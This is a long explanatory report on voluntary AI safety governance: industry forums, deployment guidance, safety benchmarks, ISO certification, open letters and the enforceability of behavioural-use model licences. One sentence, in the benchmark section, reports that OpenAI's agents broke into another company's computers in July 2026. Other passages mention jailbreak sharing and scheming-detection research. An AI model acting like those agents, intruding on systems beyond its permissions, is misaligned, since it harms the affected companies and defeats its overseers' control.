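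The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the criteria for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, publishes its guidelines for reducing their risks, and has a safety process that can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The criteria do not include later audits or a procedure for expelling a member.

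The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer slightly less than a year behind the leaders could still qualify for membership.

The members did not sign an agreement on sharing information until March 2025. It covers flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if Google found a prompt that made its model explain how to grow a pathogen, it could warn Anthropic, whose model may respond to the same prompt. Anthropic could then block the prompt before criminals find it.

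Frontier Model Forum members share information voluntarily, and only members receive it. In its 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum said that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used what they learned to improve their safeguards. It also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much each company contributes or whether it withholds its most embarrassing flaws.

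The Frontier Model Forum's founders and four philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, which gives research grants, in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The Forum took over the fund after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 organisations that had received more than $5 million in total. They were chosen from over 100 proposals and included universities and independent groups such as Apollo Research, which was building tools to detect AI agents that scheme against their users. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow, urgent research projects, according to its *AI Safety Fund*.

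### Advice for different models and releases

In October 2023, the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit group that large technology companies founded in 2016, published guidance for developers of foundation models. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, helped to prepare it.

The Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) lists 22 guidelines, but few developers need all of them. A developer selects the type of model and release on the group's website and receives a list of "baseline" practices and more demanding "recommended" ones.

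The list for advanced open models applies to Meta's Llama 2, for example, because *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives Llama as an example of an "advanced" model and Meta published the weights. Partnership on AI published the guidance three months after Meta released Llama 2, so the comparison below cannot show whether Meta followed it. The details of the release come from Meta's own documents.

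| Baseline practice for an advanced open model | What Meta did with Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| Red-team the model, partly with outside experts | Used more than 350 testers, including outside contractors |
| Publish the "key ingredients", such as the model's size, architecture and training data | Published the size and architecture, but described the data only in general terms |
| Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Did so |
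| Build in safety features that users cannot easily remove | Trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests, but also released a version without that training |
| Monitor feedback from users | Set up a channel for reporting harmful output |

The fourth practice is the hardest to meet. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), a checklist for open models, acknowledges that malicious retraining can defeat safeguards. It also gives other organisations some of the work. For example, a hosting service could review complaints about the models it offers, and an app developer could add its own filters.

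For an open music generator, PAI lists the licence as a recommended practice instead of a baseline one. It provides no checklist for the open release of a frontier model, because it advises developers to keep control of such a model until there is more evidence that its risks are manageable. If a developer offers the model through its own servers, the baseline practices include checking users' identity or eligibility, filtering content and giving outside testers enough time and access.

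PAI's definition of "frontier" weakens this advice. A frontier model must significantly advance on the current state of the art, so a company could publish the weights of a model that only equals the best one on the market and follow the list for advanced models. PAI tells developers to choose the higher category if unsure, but leaves the choice to them.

The guidance has no signatories, and Partnership on AI (PAI) has no procedure for checking whether developers follow it. PAI's work on the subject also seems to have slowed. In August 2026, the newest post on the project's *Workstream* page was from November 2024.

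### A common safety test

MLCommons, a non-profit engineering group known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, formed its safety group in October 2023. Google, one of the backers, compared the aim to the five-star safety ratings that car makers advertise (Sinha and Croak, 2023, *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons*). Those ratings let buyers compare cars without reading crash reports, and there was no similar rating for chatbots.

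A trial version followed in April 2024, with results for more than a dozen unnamed systems. The full test, AILuminate, came out that December. Its developers included researchers from Stanford and Columbia universities and engineers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

AILuminate sends a chatbot prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and hate speech. Other AI models judge the answers, and the chatbot's grade depends largely on how it compares with a reference system. Unlike China's standards committee, MLCommons sets no pass mark that a chatbot must reach before release.

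The first version of the MLCommons test covered only English and only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. MLCommons left out hazards that take longer to appear, including bias, so a chatbot could do well on the test and still rank women's CVs below men's. A test of single answers also could not show whether an agent would break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

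No system received the top grade, "Excellent", in that version. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* later tested how well systems resist jailbreaks, and again none was excellent. These results suggest that the test was not designed to flatter the companies that helped to build it. But MLCommons removed the systems' names from the jailbreak results, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer product.

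### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 to promote open AI, including open-weight models. The founding members included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the US space agency NASA, and many universities. PAI and MLCommons also joined. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* points out that Google and Microsoft did not join.

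In its launch statement, the AI Alliance promised to develop safety tests and a catalogue of vetted safety tools. It also promised to support open models, hardware, education and public debate about regulation. The statement did not require members to test their own models or to withhold dangerous ones.

Reports at the time, including PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development*, put the Alliance members' combined research and development spending at more than $80 billion a year. That figure covers all their research and development, and does not show how much they gave to the Alliance.

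The Alliance later formed two non-profit bodies, a research laboratory and a trade association. Representatives of IBM and Meta were the association's first co-chairs. In 2026 the association was collecting fees to pay for advocacy, including "targeted education" for Congress. The highest-paying members get a seat on the committee that steers this work, according to the AI Alliance's membership page. The Forum says it does not lobby, though its director has testified before Congress.

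### What an ISO certificate shows

Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, and correct problems. ISO publishes the standard but does not certify anyone, so an organisation that wants a certificate pays an independent body to audit these arrangements. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year, and the auditor can withdraw it.

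The audit gives customers independent confirmation that the company had a working process for managing AI in the part of the business the auditor examined, which may be a single product. It does not show that any model passed a particular safety test, and as with the NIST framework, the company decides how much risk to accept.

Large developers have adopted the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Amazon's cloud business had one by then. Singapore's government-owned AI Verify Foundation has aligned its testing framework with the standard, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, so a certificate brings no presumption of compliance with the Act.

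### The open letters

The people who signed the year's best-known appeals made no promises in them. On 22 March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter to all AI laboratories. The signers asked them to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

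The signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who was then setting up xAI. Most had no power to stop a training run. A company that paused alone would have given its rivals six months to catch up, so the signers asked for a pause that everyone could verify. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, also opposed the letter, arguing that it distracted people from present harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

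In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. The company heads could sign it more easily than the pause letter because it did not call for any specific action by their companies. Their signatures put on record that people building frontier models considered them potentially catastrophic, which made it harder for those companies to dismiss the danger later.

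### Why companies join, and who benefits

Companies benefit from these groups in practical ways. One company's warning about a jailbreak is useful to its rivals, but exchanging information with competitors can break competition law. The Forum's members therefore spent a year working out legal protections. A shared test costs less than several separate ones, and a certificate can help a company win customers.

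Members can also influence the rules that later bind them. Partnership on AI offered its guidance as a model for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*. A company whose existing practices become the legal standard has less to change than a newcomer does.

Critics charge that industry groups serve the companies that already dominate the market. The Frontier Model Forum's structure supports this charge, since its members pay for it and their representatives make up its board. In October 2023, the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* promised an advisory board with "a range of perspectives" within months, but the Forum's later description of its governance mentions only the director and the members' board.

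The Forum may also protect its members' business. In April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using it to share ways of detecting Chinese rivals that trained their own models on the outputs of the three companies' models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that cites Bloomberg. Models copied this way can lack the original's safeguards, so the companies have a safety reason to prevent copying as well as an obvious commercial one.

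There is less evidence that the Forum has harmed smaller companies. It cannot keep them off the market, and its fund has paid for independent research that anyone may use. Wang and colleagues gave Forum members higher scores for keeping their White House promises, although the Forum admits only companies that already have safety processes.

The charge is harder to apply to the AI Alliance because its founders presented it as an alternative to the dominant developers. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) describes it as a challenge to them. But IBM and Meta are also very large companies. PYMNTS explains that a company that releases an open model can sell products built on it while outsiders help to improve the technology.

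The incumbents' influence could grow if they start to certify other people's work. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026)). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

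The AI companies modelled their planned standards body on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies have not explained how their body would enforce its standards, and they now plan to run it without government oversight.

According to Stan, the three companies had wanted federal oversight and dropped the idea only after a draft executive order did not get enough support in the Trump administration. This counts against the view that they simply wanted to avoid supervision, but it does not settle whether the body would favour them, because government backing could also have given their standards more force against smaller rivals.

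## How does a behavioural-use licence work?

A behavioural-use licence forbids certain uses of a model. It applies to the people who download the model, whereas industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum mostly deal with the companies that build models. The licence usually requires downloaders to pass its restrictions on to anyone who gets the model from them. Tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face carry such a licence, but the licences' share of all licensed models there roughly halved between January 2024 and 2025. In April 2026, Google dropped the use restrictions from its newest open-weight models.

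### Between publishing and withholding

Before these licences existed, a developer who feared misuse could either publish a model without restrictions or hold some of it back. OpenAI at first released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, and later offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022, first posted in 2020) proposed that developers could instead publish the whole model under a licence that forbids particular uses.

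Several of them belonged to the RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes "Responsible AI Licences" (RAILs). According to the group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, it began in 2019, and its first licences covered source code and finished software; licences for models came later.

Contractor and colleagues wanted licences to complement legislation, because legislatures were slow and often lacked technical expertise. A developer could attach a licence to a model on the day of its release.

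The paper also shows how to turn a principle into a contract term. The Montreal Declaration, a statement of AI ethics, says that people should know when an AI system has made a decision that affects them. The corresponding licence term requires whoever uses the model to tell them.

Other sample clauses address a model's known weaknesses. One weather model was trained on data from the north-eastern United States and predicted badly elsewhere, so its clause bans using it to forecast weather outside that region. Licences have an advantage over legislation in such cases, because the developer knows where the model fails and a legislature is unlikely to write a rule for a single weather model.

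A restriction can also be too vague to be useful. The licence for JSON, a common data format, requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can convince themselves that they comply.

### The four parts of a licence

A behavioural-use licence normally grants rights, lists forbidden uses, requires users to pass the restrictions on (the flow-down clause) and sets out what happens after a breach. These parts differ between two well-known examples, the licence that the international research project BigScience (2022) wrote for its language model BLOOM and Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*.

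| Part | BLOOM | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of rights | Anyone may use, change and share the model free of charge | The same, except for companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| Forbidden uses | 13, listed in the licence itself | A longer list, in a separate acceptable use policy |
| Flow-down | Any agreement covering the model or a version of it must include the restrictions | Anyone who receives the model or a version of it must get a copy of the licence |
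| Termination | No general clause | Meta may end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

The grant gives the other parts their force. If the developer owns rights in the model, nobody may copy it without permission, and the developer can attach conditions to that permission. (How far copyright covers a model's weights is uncertain.)

Some of BLOOM's restrictions depend on the user's intent, and others on the effect of the use. A person who spreads false information breaks the terms only if they mean to harm others. But the ban on discrimination also covers any use that "has the effect" of discriminating on legally protected grounds. An employer who sorts CVs with BLOOM would break the licence if the tool scored women lower for being women, even if nobody intended this. The rejected applicant would gain little, because the agreement is between BigScience and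 the employer and gives the applicant no right to an explanation or compensation.

Licences restrict different uses, which can produce odd results. BLOOM's list of restrictions does not mention weapons or war, so an army could have used the model to plan a lawful operation, whereas Llama 2's policy forbids military uses. BLOOM's list does forbid law enforcement uses such as predicting who will commit a crime. Llama 2's policy has no specific ban on predictive policing, so a police force might have been able to use that model for it.

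Licences differ most on termination. The model licence by Contractor and colleagues let the developer respond to a breach by disabling the software, demanding every copy back and publicising the breach on its website for a year. BigScience left these powers out. It described its copyright grant as "irrevocable" but also subject to the licence's terms, so what a user loses after a breach is open to dispute. BigCode, which released a model for writing software, later stated explicitly that the grant depends on compliance with the restrictions.

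BigScience reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", though it cannot access a copy on somebody else's computer. The same paragraph of the licence requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, so that they would adopt a fix if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw. Some developers objected that this could force them to pay for an update that made the model worse, and a later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the requirement.

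### From BLOOM to an insurer's chatbot

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes BLOOM (trains it further on a smaller set of data) to answer questions about insurance. The firm sells the new model to an insurer, which puts it on a website as a chatbot. The RAIL Initiative uses a similar example to explain its licences.

| Step | Who receives something | What must travel with it |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience publishes BLOOM | The software firm | The full licence |
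| The firm sells its fine-tuned version | The insurer | The use restrictions, as an enforceable term of the sales contract; notice that they apply; a copy of the licence; a note on each file that the firm changed; the original copyright notices |
| The insurer puts the chatbot online | The insurer's customers | The use restrictions, as an enforceable term of the website's conditions; notice that they apply |

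The insurer must pass the restrictions on to its customers because BigScience counts hosting a model as distributing it. Under many open-source licences, a company that only runs software on its own servers does not have to pass anything on. Most people who use a chatbot never download a model, so without BigScience's wider definition the restrictions would not reach them. It is less clear whether the customers must also get a copy of the full licence, because the licence requires one for "recipients of the Model" and the customers receive only its answers.

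Under these restrictions, the insurer's chatbot would have to make clear that a machine wrote its replies, and it could not interpret a customer's blood test. The insurer also could not let it reject claims without human involvement, because BigScience forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights.

The software firm can still charge for its version, keep the new weights secret and add terms of its own. BigScience released the source code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, so these restrictions do not apply to the code.

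A rival might try to avoid the restrictions by collecting thousands of the chatbot's answers and training a new model to imitate it. That model would need the same restrictions, because BigScience's definition of a derivative includes models made from BLOOM's output to perform similarly. The main weakness is that the licence relies on each party to pass the restrictions on to the next. If the software firm leaves them out of its sales contract, the insurer may never learn of them.

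### RAIL, OpenRAIL and other terms

The RAIL Initiative counts a licence as a RAIL if it restricts harmful uses and requires all downstream users to pass on at least the same restrictions. Letters at the end of a licence's name show what it covers: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. For example, "OpenRAIL-M" is an open licence for a model.

The group added the word "Open" after BLOOM's release, because people kept asking whether they could share the model. An OpenRAIL lets anyone use, change, share and sell the work without paying a fee, as long as the restrictions go with it. Other RAILs can be much more restrictive. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* cites OPT-175 and SEER, two models from Meta whose licences allowed only research, which ruled out even harmless commercial uses.

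| Type of terms | Example | May a business use the model? | May users share changed versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL | BLOOM | Yes | Yes, with the use restrictions |
| Research-only licence | OPT-175 | No | Depends on the licence |
| Llama licence | Llama 2 | Yes, unless it was already very large | Yes, with Meta's terms |
| Policy for a hosted service | OpenAI's usage policies | Usually | No, because users never receive the model |

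Llama 2's licence contains behavioural restrictions, but it isn't an OpenRAIL, because it also has limits that protect Meta from competitors and have little to do with harm. Fortune (2023) noted that a company needed Meta's separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the calendar month before the release. The clause therefore excluded a few companies that were already that large, while a start-up that reached 700 million users in 2025 could keep using Llama 2. Another clause forbids using the model or its output to improve other large language models.

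Meta kept the threshold for Llama 3.2, counting from that model's release. Other developers have copied the idea. *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (Toscano, 2025) describes a licence for Qwen, a Chinese model family, that limits use in products with more than 100 million active users.

An acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses that a licence or service contract incorporates by reference. The policy is harder to enforce for downloaded weights than for a hosted service, whose developer can cut off access for anyone who breaks it.

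The policy is usually on a separate web page, so the developer can change it. Toscano criticises the DeepSeek and Grok licences for this. BLOOM's restrictions, by contrast, are part of a licence dated 19 May 2022. Changing the policy lets a developer respond to new kinds of misuse, but it could also prohibit the way a company uses the model after that company has spent a year building a product on it.

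### Which uses developers forbid

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) groups 77 clauses from seven behavioural-use licences by meaning, leaving 22 distinct restrictions. The seven include the licences for the BLOOM family of models, Llama 2, the language model Falcon and the robotics platform GRID.

Almost all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most protect privacy. They differ more on medical and military uses. Falcon's licence has comparatively few restrictions. Nearly every clause bans a use outright, but some allow exceptions, such as medical advice under a doctor's supervision.

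The researchers also interviewed four developers who had released models or software under such licences. All four had wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. They found existing open-source licences a poor fit for AI, but writing a new one was hard. One said licensing was "not our expertise", and another worried that users could not tell one customised licence from another. Four interviews are too few to show what developers in general think, and since all four had chosen a behavioural-use licence, they could not explain why most developers do not.

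McDuff and colleagues concluded that the licences needed standard clauses with some room for customisation. Some of the researchers belong to the RAIL Initiative, so they had an interest in the licences' success. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, illustrates the case for some customisation. It was adapted from BigScience's licence but omits the duty to disclose that a machine produced the content and the ban on impersonating people. The disclosure duty was written with text in mind. Omitting the impersonation ban is harder to defend, because an image generator is well suited to impersonation.

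In March 2024 the group put a licence generator online. Users start with ten compulsory restrictions and can add up to 15 more. By May 2025 they had created 308 licences, excluding obvious tests, and about half had customised restrictions. The research-only type was the most popular. Users seldom chose the clauses on warfare and on injury or death. The follow-up study, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025), suggests that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm. If so, licences written by individual developers will tend to miss the dangers that most worry governments.

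### How many models carry these licences

The 2024 study also counted licences on Hugging Face. In September 2022, 209 models had a RAIL, about 1 per cent of those with any licence. By January 2023 there were 4,035, or 10 per cent, and a year later 41,700, or 24 per cent. Only Apache 2.0 was more common. The study counted Llama 2's licence separately and found it on another 3,566 models.

The 2025 follow-up put the share at 12.1 per cent, but the number of models had grown so much that the count still rose.

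| Date of count | Models on Hugging Face | Models with a licence | Models with a behavioural-use licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Not stated | 174,163 | 41,700 (24%), without Llama 2 |
| 2025 | 1,704,180 | Almost 650,000 | About 79,000 (12.1%) |
| May 2026 | About 2.9 million | Almost a million | Share not stated |

The calculated figure of 79,000 assumes that 12.1 per cent refers to models with a licence. The study's other numbers support this, because it gives open-source licences a share of 61.5 per cent. If that meant 61.5 per cent of all 1.7 million models, over a million would have open-source licences, far more than had any licence. The two counts may also differ in scope, because the 2025 study treats all licences with behavioural restrictions as RAILs and so may include Llama's. If it does, the real fall in share was steeper.

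The study describes adoption of behavioural-use licences as increasing, and the number of adoptions did nearly double. However, developers who chose a licence in 2025 were less likely to choose this kind than those who chose a licence a year earlier.

Neither number measures how many developers thought about misuse and decided to restrict it. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and publishes the result has to keep its restrictions, so one popular model can produce thousands of entries. This is largely why image generators were the most common kind of model with a RAIL in January 2024. The same effect probably helps explain the fall. Qwen had become the most common starting point for new models by October 2025, according to Toscano, and the 2025 study lists it among the families with open-source licences.

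The number of entries is also a weak measure of use. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads in January 2024, behind Apache, MIT (another short open-source licence) and Creative Commons licences.

The latest scan, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, covered about 2.9 million models in May 2026. OpenRAIL was the third most common licence family, after Apache and MIT. Fewer than a third of the licensed models used OpenRAIL or another licence not approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source.

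RedMonk's most important finding may be that almost 70 per cent of the models on the platform had no licence, so their developers had not chosen between restricted and unrestricted use. RedMonk also warns that some labels are wrong, because developers have put an Apache licence on models they trained using Llama, which Meta's terms do not permit.

### Why Google dropped its restrictions

Some developers have switched between behavioural-use and open-source licences. Stable Diffusion moved from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about restrictions that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

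Google made the most prominent switch on 2 April 2026, when it released its Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0. Older Gemma models remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which share some features with BLOOM's licence and others with Llama 2's. The terms incorporate a separate list of prohibited uses, require anyone who shares or hosts a model to pass the list on, and let Google end the agreement after a breach. The user must then delete every copy of the model.

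| | Older Gemma models | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Google's prohibited use policy | None beyond the law |
| Terms for a changed version | Must include Google's restrictions | The developer may choose, but must keep Apache's notices |
| Ending the licence for harmful use | Google may do so | Apache has no such clause |

Google's terms prohibit using older Gemma models to write hateful messages, even legal ones, but its terms for Gemma 4 do not.

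Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) attributes the change to developers' need for "autonomy, control, and clarity". Developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, and Google wanted them to build without navigating "prescriptive terms of service". The announcement does not discuss what the old restrictions had achieved or what would replace them.

The complaint about clarity is reasonable, because a company's lawyers already know Apache 2.0 but would have to study Google's own terms and check whether a planned product fell under a prohibited use. Google also had a commercial reason to drop the restrictions, since it was competing for developers with models such as Qwen that came without them. If competition was the deciding factor, use restrictions have the same weakness as other promises that put a company at a disadvantage, since its rivals don't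 have to make them.

Apache 2.0 allows people who modify a model to add restrictions to their own version. For example, a hospital supplier could fine-tune Gemma 4 and forbid its customers to use the new version for diagnosis. Anyone could still use the original without that restriction.

### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers reject use restrictions on principle. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". In April 2026, the licensing manager of the Free Software Foundation, a campaign group, called RAILs "nonfree and unethical", according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

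The foundation's founder, Richard Stallman, had already made the fullest case against such restrictions in ordinary software. *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* argues that a licence ban on fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. It also argues that a ban on torture would fail because the states that practise torture also run the courts and would dismiss the developer's case.

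Stallman also expects restrictions to multiply, because people disagree about what is wrong. One developer might ban military use and another might ban meat processing. A user who combined hundreds of programs would have to check every licence before starting a task, and many would give up and buy proprietary software. Above all, Stallman thinks developers should not have this power over other people, and he argues that nobody would accept a pen that came with conditions on what they could write.

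The RAIL Initiative acknowledges, in capital letters, that its licences are not open source. It still calls them "open" because people can use, adapt and sell the work for anything outside the restricted list, and it tells developers to choose an open-source licence if that suits them better. Someone with a harmless use that falls under a restriction can ask the developer for an exception. This is sensible for a hospital with a well-tested tool, but the OSI's definition of open source does not allow a licence to require such permission.

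Contractor and colleagues reply that a restriction can work without a lawsuit. Large organisations have lawyers check the licence before staff may use software, and will usually avoid breaching it. This answers Stallman's objection for a cautious bank, but not for a secret police force or an anonymous harasser. The restrictions will probably have the most effect on users who were already inclined to obey rules.

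Stallman's worry about conflicting terms has proved partly right. McDuff and colleagues accept that a product built from parts under different RAILs will probably have to follow the stricter terms. Some open-source licences, such as version 3 of the GPL, forbid added restrictions, so developers cannot put a RAIL on code released under them. But the restrictions have not multiplied as much as Stallman feared. The 2025 study found that most developers draw on about 25 clauses, often in similar words.

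The comparison with a pen is less convincing for AI, because a capable model might be able to tell a user how to make a nerve agent. Stallman accepts that developers may decide what a program can do, which for a model could mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data or training it to refuse dangerous requests. For an open-weight model, such limits are a better safeguard than a licence clause if they last, but other people can often remove the refusals with further training.

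The Free Software Foundation also objects that RAILs do not require developers to release the training data and code that people need to understand and control a model. This is true, but most models under Apache 2.0 or MIT also come without their training data.

The two sides disagree more about who should prevent harm than about the harm itself. An early draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition left responsible use to "a separate conversation", including government regulation. McDuff and colleagues agree that governments are better placed to deal with a new technology in the long run, but they recommend licences partly because laws come late. That argument weakens wherever a good law comes into force, though their other argument, that developers know their own models' particular faults, does not depend on how quickly legislatures act.

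## Can a behavioural-use licence be enforced?

A developer can rarely enforce a behavioural-use licence against someone who has downloaded its model. It usually cannot see the misuse, and under US law it may have no rights in the model to license and no contract with the person responsible. People who build on a model also often don't pass on its licence terms. The terms still influence companies that want to avoid legal trouble, but they do little to stop people who intend harm.

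Take the employer whose BLOOM-based tool scores women's CVs lower, in breach of the licence. BigScience would first have to find out about it.

### Finding the violation

The employer runs BLOOM on its own computers, which send nothing back to BigScience. BigScience would probably learn of the discrimination only from a whistleblower, a journalist or an applicant's lawsuit.

Companies that host their own models can at least close accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes this case but adds that it is unclear how closely such companies monitor their users.

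Automatic scans of public code can find programs that use a restricted model. But as McDuff and colleagues point out, a scan may not show how people use the program. They support behavioural-use licences, yet they call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". They suggest that fingerprinting and watermarking could help.

A fingerprint is a hidden feature that identifies a model, such as an odd answer its developer trained it to give to a secret prompt. If a company offers a chatbot to the public, the developer can type in the prompt to check whether the chatbot runs on its model. This would not work for a CV-sorting tool that only the employer's staff can use.

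A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. It could link a fake news story to the model that generated it, even if the developer had no access to the user's computer. But many watermarks depend on the software that runs the model, and anyone with the weights can replace that software.

Both techniques identify the model, but the developer must also prove the forbidden use. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. Similarly, a watermark on the employer's list of scores would not show that the scores were unfair. BigScience would also need to know the applicants' sex and qualifications.

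McDuff and colleagues also propose a public forum for reporting violations, which would help small developers that cannot monitor the use of their models. They expect that some developers without better tools will instead try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks.

### Does the developer own the weights?

Suppose one of the employer's staff tells BigScience about the scores. BigScience's strongest claim would be for copyright infringement, because copyright binds everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence can be conditions of the permission to copy. Someone who breaks such a condition can be liable for infringement.

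Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, think that this claim would probably fail because model weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright. They give two main reasons:

- **No human author.** US copyright protects only what a person creates. In 2023 the Copyright Office said that someone who merely writes a prompt is not the author of the resulting picture, because the machine decides how to carry out the instruction. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers.
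- **Function.** Copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation. Weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people cannot easily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The distinction is reasonable, but they are predicting what courts will do and cite no US ruling on weights.

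A developer could try to claim copyright in something other than the weights. It might say that the model embodies its selection of training data, but other people own most of that data, and automated filtering of the web involves little creativity. The claim would also be awkward for a company defending itself against authors who say its model contains their books. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model, but users can switch to different software.

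Even if BigScience owned copyright in the weights, it might not be able to enforce that copyright against the employer. US courts distinguish between conditions of a copyright licence and ordinary promises. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an appeals court treated a term as a condition only if it was connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. A ban on discrimination has little to do with copying, so a court might treat it as a promise that BigScience can enforce only under contract law.

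### Who has agreed to the terms?

A licence is a contract only if the user accepted it. US courts generally enforce terms if the user clicked "I agree", and refuse if the terms were merely posted on the website. Meta and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, now require people to accept the licence before downloading a model from the official page. An employer who downloads Meta's Llama this way has probably made a contract with the company.

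Many people get models from someone other than the developer. Henderson and Lemley note that users regularly upload their own copies with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to any terms. In a 2024 case about websites, a court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data could see the posts without logging in, so Meta's terms did not cover what it did.

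The flow-down clause is meant to solve this problem, but a contract binds only the parties to it. If the software firm that sold its version of BLOOM to an insurer had left out the restrictions, BigScience might have a claim against the firm but would have no contract with the insurer. BigScience could instead rely on copyright and make the restrictions a condition of the insurer's permission to copy the model, but the insurer needs that permission only if copyright protects the weights.

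### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

Even if the employer accepted the licence, it could argue that federal copyright law displaces BigScience's contract claim, under a doctrine called copyright pre-emption. Contracts come under state law, and Congress did not want states to create their own versions of copyright. Pre-emption can apply even to material that has no copyright, because Congress may have left that material free for everyone to use.

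The Copyright Act expressly bars state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. Courts usually allow a claim if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a contract always provides one.

| Case | What the defendant did | Could the contract claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (Seventh Circuit, 1996) | Made commercial use of a database, which its licence prohibited | Yes, because a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright |
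| *ML Genius v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2022) | Allegedly copied song lyrics that the Genius website had transcribed, against its terms | No, because Genius was trying to control copying |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (federal trial court in California, 2024) | Collected and sold public posts from X, against its terms | No, because the claim conflicted with the aims of copyright law |

Many courts follow *ProCD*, but Henderson and Lemley think that the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, do not. Each circuit is a division of the federal courts with its own appeals court, so the same licence could be enforceable in Chicago (Seventh Circuit) but not in New York (Second Circuit).

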